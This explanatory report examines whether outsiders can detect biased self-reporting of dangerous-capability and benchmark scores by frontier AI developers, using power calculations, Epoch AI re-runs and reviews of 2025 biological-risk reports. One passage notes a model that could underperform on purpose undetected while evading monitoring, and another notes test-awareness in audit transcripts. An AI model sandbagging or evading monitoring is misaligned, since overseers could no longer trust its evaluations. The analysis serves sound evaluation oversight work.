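# Can outside scrutiny detect or deter biased self-assessment by frontier AI developers?

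## How AI developers report on their own models, and how outsiders check

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks. They describe the tests and results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), published with the model. Most developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for, which results count as dangerous and how they will respond to those results. They took on much of this voluntarily, though laws such as California's SB 53 now require some of it.

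The company that develops a model usually also chooses the tests, runs them, scores them and publishes its own interpretation of the results. Governments, researchers and journalists mostly have only that published report to judge whether the results are biased. Results are biased if they are systematically higher or lower than a fair and thorough test would have given, for whatever reason.

### From test to conclusion

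Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, describes the whole process in unusual detail. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The part on biological and chemical weapons is the easiest to follow.

The process starts with a threshold, the result at which a safety framework or evaluation plan requires a different conclusion or stronger safeguards. A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic used indirect tests. Experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help, five PhD-level biologists worked through a tabletop exercise, and the model did automated tasks such as designing RNA sequences. A developer that wants a reassuring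 result can bias the assessment by choosing tests the model will probably fail, or by retiring a test once the model starts passing it. Developers can also have good reasons to retire tests. Anthropic dropped its automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, and it plans to drop a test on evading DNA screening because it doubts that a high score means a viable virus. Outsiders can read these reasons but have little means of checking them.

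Developers also choose the model version, prompts and tools. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses will score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, regardless of what it knows. Anthropic therefore ran several tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without those safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused. Results also depend on the resources a model is given. On the RNA task, each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In a second condition, each had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than in the first.

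Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a capability, affects a model's score. Weak elicitation is probably the easiest bias to introduce without noticing. A team that stops improving its prompts once the score looks safe has biased the result without lying. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that readers often cannot tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, poor elicitation or safeguards that the testers left on.

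Developers can also choose which runs and scores to report. Anthropic sampled eight attempts per model on the RNA task, and a developer in that position could publish the mean, the median or the best. Selective reporting means seeing the results first and then choosing which runs, model variants, tests or analyses to publish. Anthropic changed its measures on this task after finding that two new ones separated recent models better, but it rightly kept the old ones for comparison with the marks it had set in advance. Updating its implementation of a virology test reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old implementation, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic does not think the differences are meaningful, and it may well be right, but a less scrupulous developer could publish whichever result it preferred.

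Then the developer compares the results with the threshold. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, the first of Anthropic's two marks for that task, and it passed the single mark on a second task, about virus shells. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that the model does not cross CB-2. It treats the automated marks as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient, and it gave more weight to the human experts, who found few new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Among the experts, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third scored it zero out of four. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out how much the conclusion depends on such human-run evaluations.

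A conclusion of this kind can be sensible, but it leaves room for bias in how the developer weighs the evidence and in where and when it sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, including the one for CB-2. Outsiders could rule out that a threshold was set to fit the results only if the developer had committed to its plan beforehand, for instance with a hash commitment, a short published code that lets others check later that a hidden document hasn't been changed.

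The last step is the model report, where a developer can leave out results, describe them vaguely or misstate them. As examples of misstatement in other industries, McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They do not accuse AI developers of anything comparable on safety tests. A false number, a discarded run and half-hearted prompting can all produce the same published figure, so outsiders may be able to show statistically that the figure is suspicious, but not what anyone intended.

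Developer bias is also separate from deliberate underperformance by a model, which could mislead an honest developer too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

### Which results a developer would like

Developers want high scores on general benchmarks (public tests of coding, mathematics and similar skills) because high scores help sell models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours alongside prices per million tokens.

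By contrast, developers often have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high score can lead to restrictions and delays. When OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", the cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, it encrypted copies of the model, monitored all of its tool use, restricted its release inside the company and paused any work that did not yet comply. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, note that companies under evaluation, in AI as elsewhere, have strong incentives to game the process. They examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, written by developers and third parties, and found that the average score for disclosing how evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2.

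The pressure to report low scores is probably strongest when a score just below a threshold would spare the developer from adding new safeguards. Anthropic already applies the safeguards for its lower biological threshold, CB-1, to its strongest models, so Mythos 5.1's high scores on the virology tasks relevant to CB-1 placed little extra burden on the company.

A frightening result can also serve as publicity. In August 2026, before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI gave transparency as its reason, and there is no need to doubt it, but the post also alerted potential customers to a very powerful model on its way. A developer can also present the same skill as both a hazard and a selling point in one document. In its September system card, Anthropic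 examines Mythos 5.1's biology skills as a weapons risk and later reports that the model leads on most of the card's life-science benchmarks. Outsiders should therefore check for danger scores that are too high as well as too low.

### Forensic tests and their power

Most outside checking is close reading of what developers publish. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, read the Mythos 5.2 system card and found that Anthropic reported signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model was aware of being tested, but gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed its behavior. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to how the same card treated the threshold for automated research. Some developers also let outsiders test a model before release, as Anthropic did with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

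A forensic test is a statistical check for signs of bias in published results, done without access to the developer's internal records. Much of its appeal is that outsiders can run it without anyone's permission. We can calculate how much it can find, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a danger test has 100 questions, and the model would get 50% right over an endless supply of similar ones. Suppose also, unrealistically, that outsiders know this true value. An honest developer will still seldom report exactly 50%, because chance affects both which questions are on the test and how the model answers them. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Here that is the square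 root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 percentage points.

The outsider flags any report more than 1.96 standard errors from the true value, which means below 40.2% or above 59.8%. Chance alone puts about 5% of honest reports outside that range, and this share is the test's false-positive rate. The test's power is the probability that it flags a bias of a given size when that bias is present. Power is only 17% if the developer understates its result by 5 points, about 52% at 10 points, and 80% at 14 points. The smallest detectable bias, defined as the bias the test would catch 80% of the time at this false-positive rate, is therefore 14 points.

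The same calculation works for any test of this kind:

**smallest detectable bias ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error**

A 5% two-sided test flags results more than 1.96 standard errors from the honest value. For 80% of biased results to fall beyond that line, they must be centered another 0.84 standard errors past it. An outsider who knows the standard error can therefore multiply it by 2.8 to find the smallest bias the test would catch 80% of the time.

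A report can therefore pass such a test and still be biased, and when a report fails, the test can overstate the bias. If the real bias in the example is 5 points, almost every report that the test catches will look at least 9.8 points too low, about twice the real bias. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes this as a general problem in experiments with low statistical power, where significant findings tend to exaggerate the real effect.

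Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. In one of Miller's worked examples, a test comparing two models on 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points or more. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers that threshold to 7.5 points. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference would take about 969 questions, even with no randomness left in the answers.

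The standard error can be too small. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss most of them. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. For example, if an outsider used the smaller figure in a test meant to flag only 5% of honest reports, it would flag about half of them.

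### Three obstacles

The outsider's task is harder in practice than in the example. Averaging over hundreds of reports would shrink the standard error, but a developer releases only a handful of major models a year and may change the tests between releases.

The true value is also unknown. Anyone who suspects a carmaker can put a sensor on the exhaust, but no instrument measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating frontier systems as not fully mature. An outsider can use a second measurement instead of the true value, but the second measurement has its own chance variation. In the example, a re-test on 100 fresh questions would raise the standard error of the comparison to 7.1 points and the smallest detectable bias to about 20 points. Re-testing on the developer's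 own questions would be far more efficient, but developers often keep those private.

Methods also differ, and this may be the worst of the three problems. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the model-and-metric combinations lacked at least one setting an outsider would need to re-run the test. Where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model-and-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than a 5% margin in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences will be due to chance, which the 5% margin does not account for, and many of the rest presumably come from differences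 in set-up.

Developers' scores also change for reasons other than bias. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because the graders, data and policies change. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, it corrected a set of health scores from a misconfigured evaluation. A gap of several points between a developer's score and an outsider's is therefore weak evidence of bias, unless the outsider can show that both ran the same test in the same way.

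Even if outsiders usually miss bias under these conditions, their scrutiny might still deter it. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. A 17% chance of exposure might be enough to deter a company that stands to lose its customers and the trust of governments, but probably not one that risks only a critical blog post.

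## Eight developers' benchmark scores, re-run by Epoch AI

The most direct way for outsiders to check a test score is to run the test again. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this for eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD experts get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. On a general benchmark like this one, the bias to look for is reported scores that are too high.

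Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each developer and compared the score in the developer's release paper, blog post or documentation with its own result under standardized settings. Epoch runs most models 16 times on this benchmark and averages the results.

Epoch then applied a z-test to each model. It treated its own score as the true one and measured the gap in units of its own standard error:

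**z = (self-reported score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error**

For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or 0.55. If chance alone caused the gap, one at least this large would occur 59% of the time, so the p-value is 0.59. Epoch would have called a gap significant if p had fallen below 0.05, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the models' gaps came close to that threshold.

| Model (developer) | Self-reported, % | Epoch's run, % | Standard error | Difference | z | p | Smallest detectable bias |
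|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 7.3 |
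| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 7.6 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 | 7.6 |

The last column, added here as an illustration, shows 2.8 times the standard error. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own, "suggesting that systematic over-estimation is rare".

### What the eight comparisons could have caught

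Epoch is probably right about large inflation, but each comparison on its own provides little evidence about small inflation. The smallest bias that a comparison would reliably detect ranges from 5.6 points for Grok 4 to 9 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If a developer had added three points to its score, the chance of a statistically significant result would have been 32% for Grok 4 and 16% for Opus 4.1.

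Finding no significant difference for any of the eight developers is only weak evidence that their scores were unbiased. If all eight were honest, each would have a 5% chance of a false alarm, so all eight would show no significant difference about 66% of the time. If every developer had inflated its score by two points, this would still happen about 35% of the time. Someone who initially thought these two cases equally likely should end up only about 65% confident that the developers were honest.

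Eight models are also too few to firmly support the claim that developers rarely inflate their scores. Even if a perfect test had found no inflation in eight randomly chosen models, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with inflated scores for up to 31% of all models.

Pooling the results helps, because it uses the size of every gap instead of a pass or a fail. The usual method, inverse-variance weighting, gives each difference a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error, so that the more precise comparisons count for more. Grok 4 gets 1/2.0², or 0.250, and Opus 4.1 gets 1/3.2², or 0.098. Applied to Epoch's figures, again as an illustration, the steps are:

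- The eight weights add up to 1.202.
- Each weight times its difference, added up, gives 0.798.
- The pooled difference is 0.798 / 1.202, or about 0.7 points.
- Its standard error is 1 / √1.202, or about 0.9 points.
- The 95% interval is the pooled difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1.1 to 2.5 points.
- The smallest detectable bias is 2.8 standard errors, or about 2.6 points.

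The pooled result is much stronger evidence than eight separate passes. It makes an average inflation of three points or more across these models implausible, though it can't distinguish an average of one or two points from none. It is also weak evidence about any one company. If a single developer had inflated its score by six points and the others had reported accurately, the pooled difference would have risen by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on the developer.

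One of the eight scores, Mistral's, wasn't self-reported. The company had published no GPQA result, so Epoch used one from a third-party evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without Mistral, the pooled difference rises to 1.1 points, with an interval of −0.8 to 3.0. Six of the seven remaining scores are higher than Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is at most weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher.

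### Assumptions behind the comparison

Epoch's z-test treats the developer's score as exact, but that score also varies by chance, especially if the developer ran the questions only once. If the error in the developer's score were independent of Epoch's and equally large, every standard error would grow by a factor of √2, and the smallest bias the pooled test could detect would rise to 3.6 points.

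However, the comparison can probably detect somewhat smaller gaps than Epoch's standard errors suggest, because both parties used the same 198 questions. Those errors include chance variation in which questions ended up on the test, and that variation cancels out when two scores come from the same questions. The results hint at this, since all eight gaps are within one standard error, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the errors were the right size for the comparison. Matching the answers question by question would make even smaller gaps detectable.

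The choice of models matters more, because Epoch used only the best model it had tested from each developer, and at least one older model would have failed. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs (z of about 3.3, p-value of about 0.001). Epoch believes the two sides used different settings, and adds that whoever runs a benchmark often doesn't report the prompt or the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). That explanation is reasonable, but a developer that had chosen its settings to raise the model's score could give the same one.

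Epoch acknowledges that its check would not capture systematic errors in its own method. Re-runs are also not fully independent of the scores they check. In a newsletter on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI says that evaluators who run a model through third-party services have to experiment a lot to try to replicate known scores. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro to rule out mistakes in CAISI's set-up. Checking against the developer's score is sensible, since a much lower score usually means a bug. But if an evaluator keeps adjusting its set-up until the scores match, and then stops, the adjustments produce some of the agreement. Epoch doesn't say whether this affected any of the eight models.

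A re-run also can't detect whether a model learned the answers in training, because such a model would do well in both the developer's test and Epoch AI's. Agreement between the two scores shows that the developer reported the result accurately, but not that the model would do as well on questions it hasn't seen.

Llama 4 Maverick passed, but it had the largest positive gap of the eight, at 2.8 points. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said of the Llama 4 benchmarks that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, which relays a Financial Times interview. The quoted remarks don't mention GPQA, and chance could easily explain the gap, so nothing ties it to what LeCun described. But if Meta had inflated this score by 2.8 points, Epoch's test would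 have had only about a one-in-six chance of flagging it.

### Larger gaps on other benchmarks

GPQA Diamond is no longer much use for this kind of check because the best models answer nearly all its questions correctly. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points. The smallest detectable bias would be 4.2 points, and the score could rise by at most 4.5. Newer comparisons use other benchmarks, and several found much larger gaps.

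Donahue's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research program SPAR, is the broadest comparison. It matches 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the difference between American and Chinese developers was not significant. The whole interval lies above Epoch's pooled interval, which has an upper end of 2.5 points.

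The two findings can both be right, because set-up matters far more on some benchmarks than on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on GPQA Diamond, its average ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. On a third benchmark, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap from changing only the programming interface.

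Mistakes in a re-run also tend to lower the score. Some services that host models return cut-off or empty answers, which the evaluator may mark as wrong. A few older models scored worse than random guessing in Epoch's GPQA runs because they put their answers in the wrong format. Developers know their own models best and usually avoid such problems, so some gap in their favor is likely even if everyone is honest. Donahue's five points are therefore better read as a rough upper limit on average inflation than as a measure of it.

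The study has its own weaknesses. A language model did much of the matching. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports that an audit found 27 methodological issues, including a bias toward reasoning versions of models. The same page presents two scores 0.2 points apart as typical of the average gap, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

Small gaps can remain unresolved even when several parties check them. *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reported scores 3 to 4 points below two that Google had published for Gemini models. One of Google's two scores was the 86.4% in Epoch's table. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had found the same shortfall. Epoch's own run scored only 1.6 points below the 86.4%, and its test can reliably detect only a bias of about 7 points or more.

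The best-known dispute is over OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 could solve over 25% of them. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released model and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025). Chance can't explain the gap. OpenAI may have used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, which would make the standard error of the difference roughly 3.7 points, about a quarter of the gap.

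There were other explanations, though. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use far more computation on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch as suggesting that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or different problems. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3 and said that the released model was different and smaller. OpenAI's number may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but anyone who took it to describe the released model was misled, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

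Epoch was not a neutral evaluator either, since OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and owned the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a plan to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so that Epoch could test OpenAI's models independently. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch's Glazer, who believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but would not vouch for it until Epoch had finished its own evaluation.

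An even wider gap appeared in September 2026, this time between two scores from the same evaluator. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a top score of 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around the model, much like a scaffold) and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI advertises the 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that press coverage widely compared that figure with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness.

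OpenAI has a fair argument for its choice. It had already shown that two settings customers get in its products raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps comparisons between companies fair, and it now publishes both kinds of score. Neither of Astra's scores is false, but they differ by 37 points, so seeing only one can mislead a reader.

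A developer can report only accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is through its choice of benchmarks. CAISI's GPQA Diamond result for V4 Pro matched DeepSeek's, and the model scored 90% against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's private software benchmark, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. V4 Pro appeared about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it harder to argue that it picked them to get this answer.

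In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan, who works on model evaluations, had found the same pattern in American companies' announcements. Chan argued that specific benchmark claims are almost always correct but that their selection and framing are misleading. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-4o 88.7% on a general knowledge test using a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step, and compared that with rivals' scores obtained without it. Without that prompt, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Such comparisons remain hard to check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party.

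### Why danger tests are harder to re-run

GPQA Diamond is close to the best case for outside checking because the questions are public, a computer can mark the answers, and anyone can pay to query the model. This may partly explain why the scores were accurate, since developers would know that any competent research group could expose an inflated one. Accurate reporting under those conditions is weak evidence about how the same developer reports on tests that nobody else can run.

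Outsiders seldom have the questions used in dangerous capability evaluations, in part because the material is hazardous and because future models might learn the answers in training. Sometimes the developer hasn't published a score to check. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, reported no results on cyberattack skills or safeguards, so CAISI had no company scores to compare with its own test results in those areas.

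Outsiders also lack access to the right version of the model. CAISI measured the capabilities of three American models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The public versions have these safeguards on, and even CAISI tested the models with their trained-in refusals intact. An ordinary outsider would get many refusals, which can hide a biased report. Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks and its developer reports 45%. An outsider tests the public version, which refuses some of the tasks, and also gets 45%, so the two scores match even though both are 15 points too low.

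Developers have an incentive to report low scores on danger tests, and an understated score is also harder for an outsider to expose than an inflated one. An outsider can expose an inflated benchmark score just by running the test competently and getting a lower score, but exposing an understated danger score requires getting a higher score than the developer did, often without the developer's knowledge of how to prompt the model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower until it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A developer that wanted a low danger score would have no reason to supply such a prompt. However, an outsider's high score would be more conclusive than a low one, because a low score might come from a bug, while completing a dangerous task shows that the model is capable of it.

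Many tests of dangerous capabilities are also small, because the tasks are long or need human experts. If a model completes half the tasks on a hypothetical 20-task test, the standard error is 11 points, and even an outsider who knew the true value could not detect a bias smaller than 31 points.

When outsiders can't re-run a test, they can sometimes re-analyze the published results. Chan did this with OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks. The study tested experts and students on five stages of the task. OpenAI reported no significant effect after applying a statistical correction that treated the stages as separate questions, which made significance harder to reach. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task and that adding them together gave a significant improvement for people who already had some expertise. OpenAI's choice was defensible, because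 the correction is standard when the questions really are separate, but it also produced the more reassuring answer. Chan could challenge that answer only because OpenAI had published results for each stage.

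## Three biological and chemical risk reports from 2025

An outsider who checks a danger assessment without re-running the tests, as Chan did with OpenAI's study, has only the published report to work with. Three model reports from April to June 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of their time.

The companies came to different conclusions about biological weapons. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* says that o3 did not reach "High", the company's threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but describes OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of doing so. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the corresponding threshold in its own framework. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, so it released the model with stronger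 safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, covered in the same report, without these safeguards. Since the conclusion about Opus 4 was to Anthropic's disadvantage, there is less reason to suspect bias in it than in the reassuring conclusions about o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.

### What the reports left out

The STREAM standard is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones. The criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the prompting, the uncertainty and the scores of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies when writing the standard. STREAM measures only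 the quality of reporting, so a poor test with thorough documentation would score well.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the three reports against STREAM. For most tests, two of the researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalizing the grades. The three researchers had helped write STREAM. It came out after the reports, so the companies had no chance to follow it.

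The best-documented tests met only about half of the applicable criteria, counting those met partially. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 criteria on one test of laboratory troubleshooting and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. A report that combined the best practice from each of the three would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partially, including 8 fully.

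The reports omitted information that matters for detecting bias. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labelled intervals. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test, but the chart still looks much less reassuring with the human scores included.

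No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question or a full account of the prompting and tools, and none specified results that would have falsified its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained which combination of results would have led it to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative set of results, published in advance, that the developer could revise as it learned more.

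### One virology test, two answers

All three companies used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI used 350 questions and had the model pick a single answer to each. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%.

SecureBio's recommended version is harder, because the model has to select every correct answer and no wrong ones. When SecureBio ran this version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded, probably wrongly, that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

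The choice of version also changes how o3 compares with people. o3 scored about one and a half times the human average of 40% on OpenAI's version, and about twice the human average of 22.1% on the harder one. There is no sign of bad faith, since OpenAI disclosed which version it had used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

A forensic test could easily produce a false positive here. An outsider who overlooked the change of format would find that OpenAI's score for o3 was 15 points above SecureBio's, a gap of roughly four standard errors with about 350 questions on each side. The outsider would then confidently flag the report for overstating the danger.

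Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Anthropic reported a mean score of 0.45 for Opus 4, but taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised it to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the mean because someone misusing the model couldn't tell which attempt was right, which is a good reason for that test. OpenAI's rules varied by type of danger test. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI counted success in any of 12 attempts on hacking challenges, often allowed one attempt on self-improvement tasks, and used the consensus of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions.

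### How many questions the tests had

The next table gives the number of questions in four of the tests and what the standard error would be if a model got half of them right. The last column is again 2.8 times the standard error, calculated as if the outsider knew the true value.

| Test | Model report | Questions or tasks | Standard error, points | Smallest detectable bias, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
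| Virology troubleshooting | o3 | 350 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Laboratory protocols, open-ended | o3 | 108 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| Hard software tasks | Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 7.7 | 21.6 |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Claude Opus 4 | 33 | 8.7 | 24.4 |

Opus 4 answered 17 of the 33 bioweapons questions better than human experts, and Anthropic's threshold was 27. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and generally weaker model, had scored 18. The standard error is near 9 percentage points, so the one-question decline could easily be due to chance. But if Opus 4 would really beat the experts on 80% of such questions, it would score 17 or lower less than once in a thousand tries. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain why it scored so far below the threshold. The result could still contain a bias of 15 percentage points, which would go undetected more often than not. Anthropic added that human grading made the scores highly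 variable, so the real uncertainty is larger than the standard error suggests.

The 108 laboratory questions have a similar problem. OpenAI compared its models' scores with the median expert's score (42%) and the experts' consensus score (54%). The 12-point gap between them is smaller than the smallest bias an outsider could reliably detect.

Published error bars don't always include all of this uncertainty. OpenAI warned that its intervals can be too narrow on small tests because they capture how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but not how much the questions vary in difficulty. Google DeepMind ran its multiple-choice benchmarks 100 times with the answer choices shuffled, which averages out most of the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which questions are on the test.

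Some of the hardest tests include very few challenges. Pattern Labs, an outside company, tested o3 on hacking and found that it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. If those four were a random sample of hard challenges, o3's true success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level.

### The Opus 4 trial

Benchmarks measure what a model knows, which is only indirect evidence of how much it would help a person. A trial with human participants gives more direct evidence. Of the seven developers that Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

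Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
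| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

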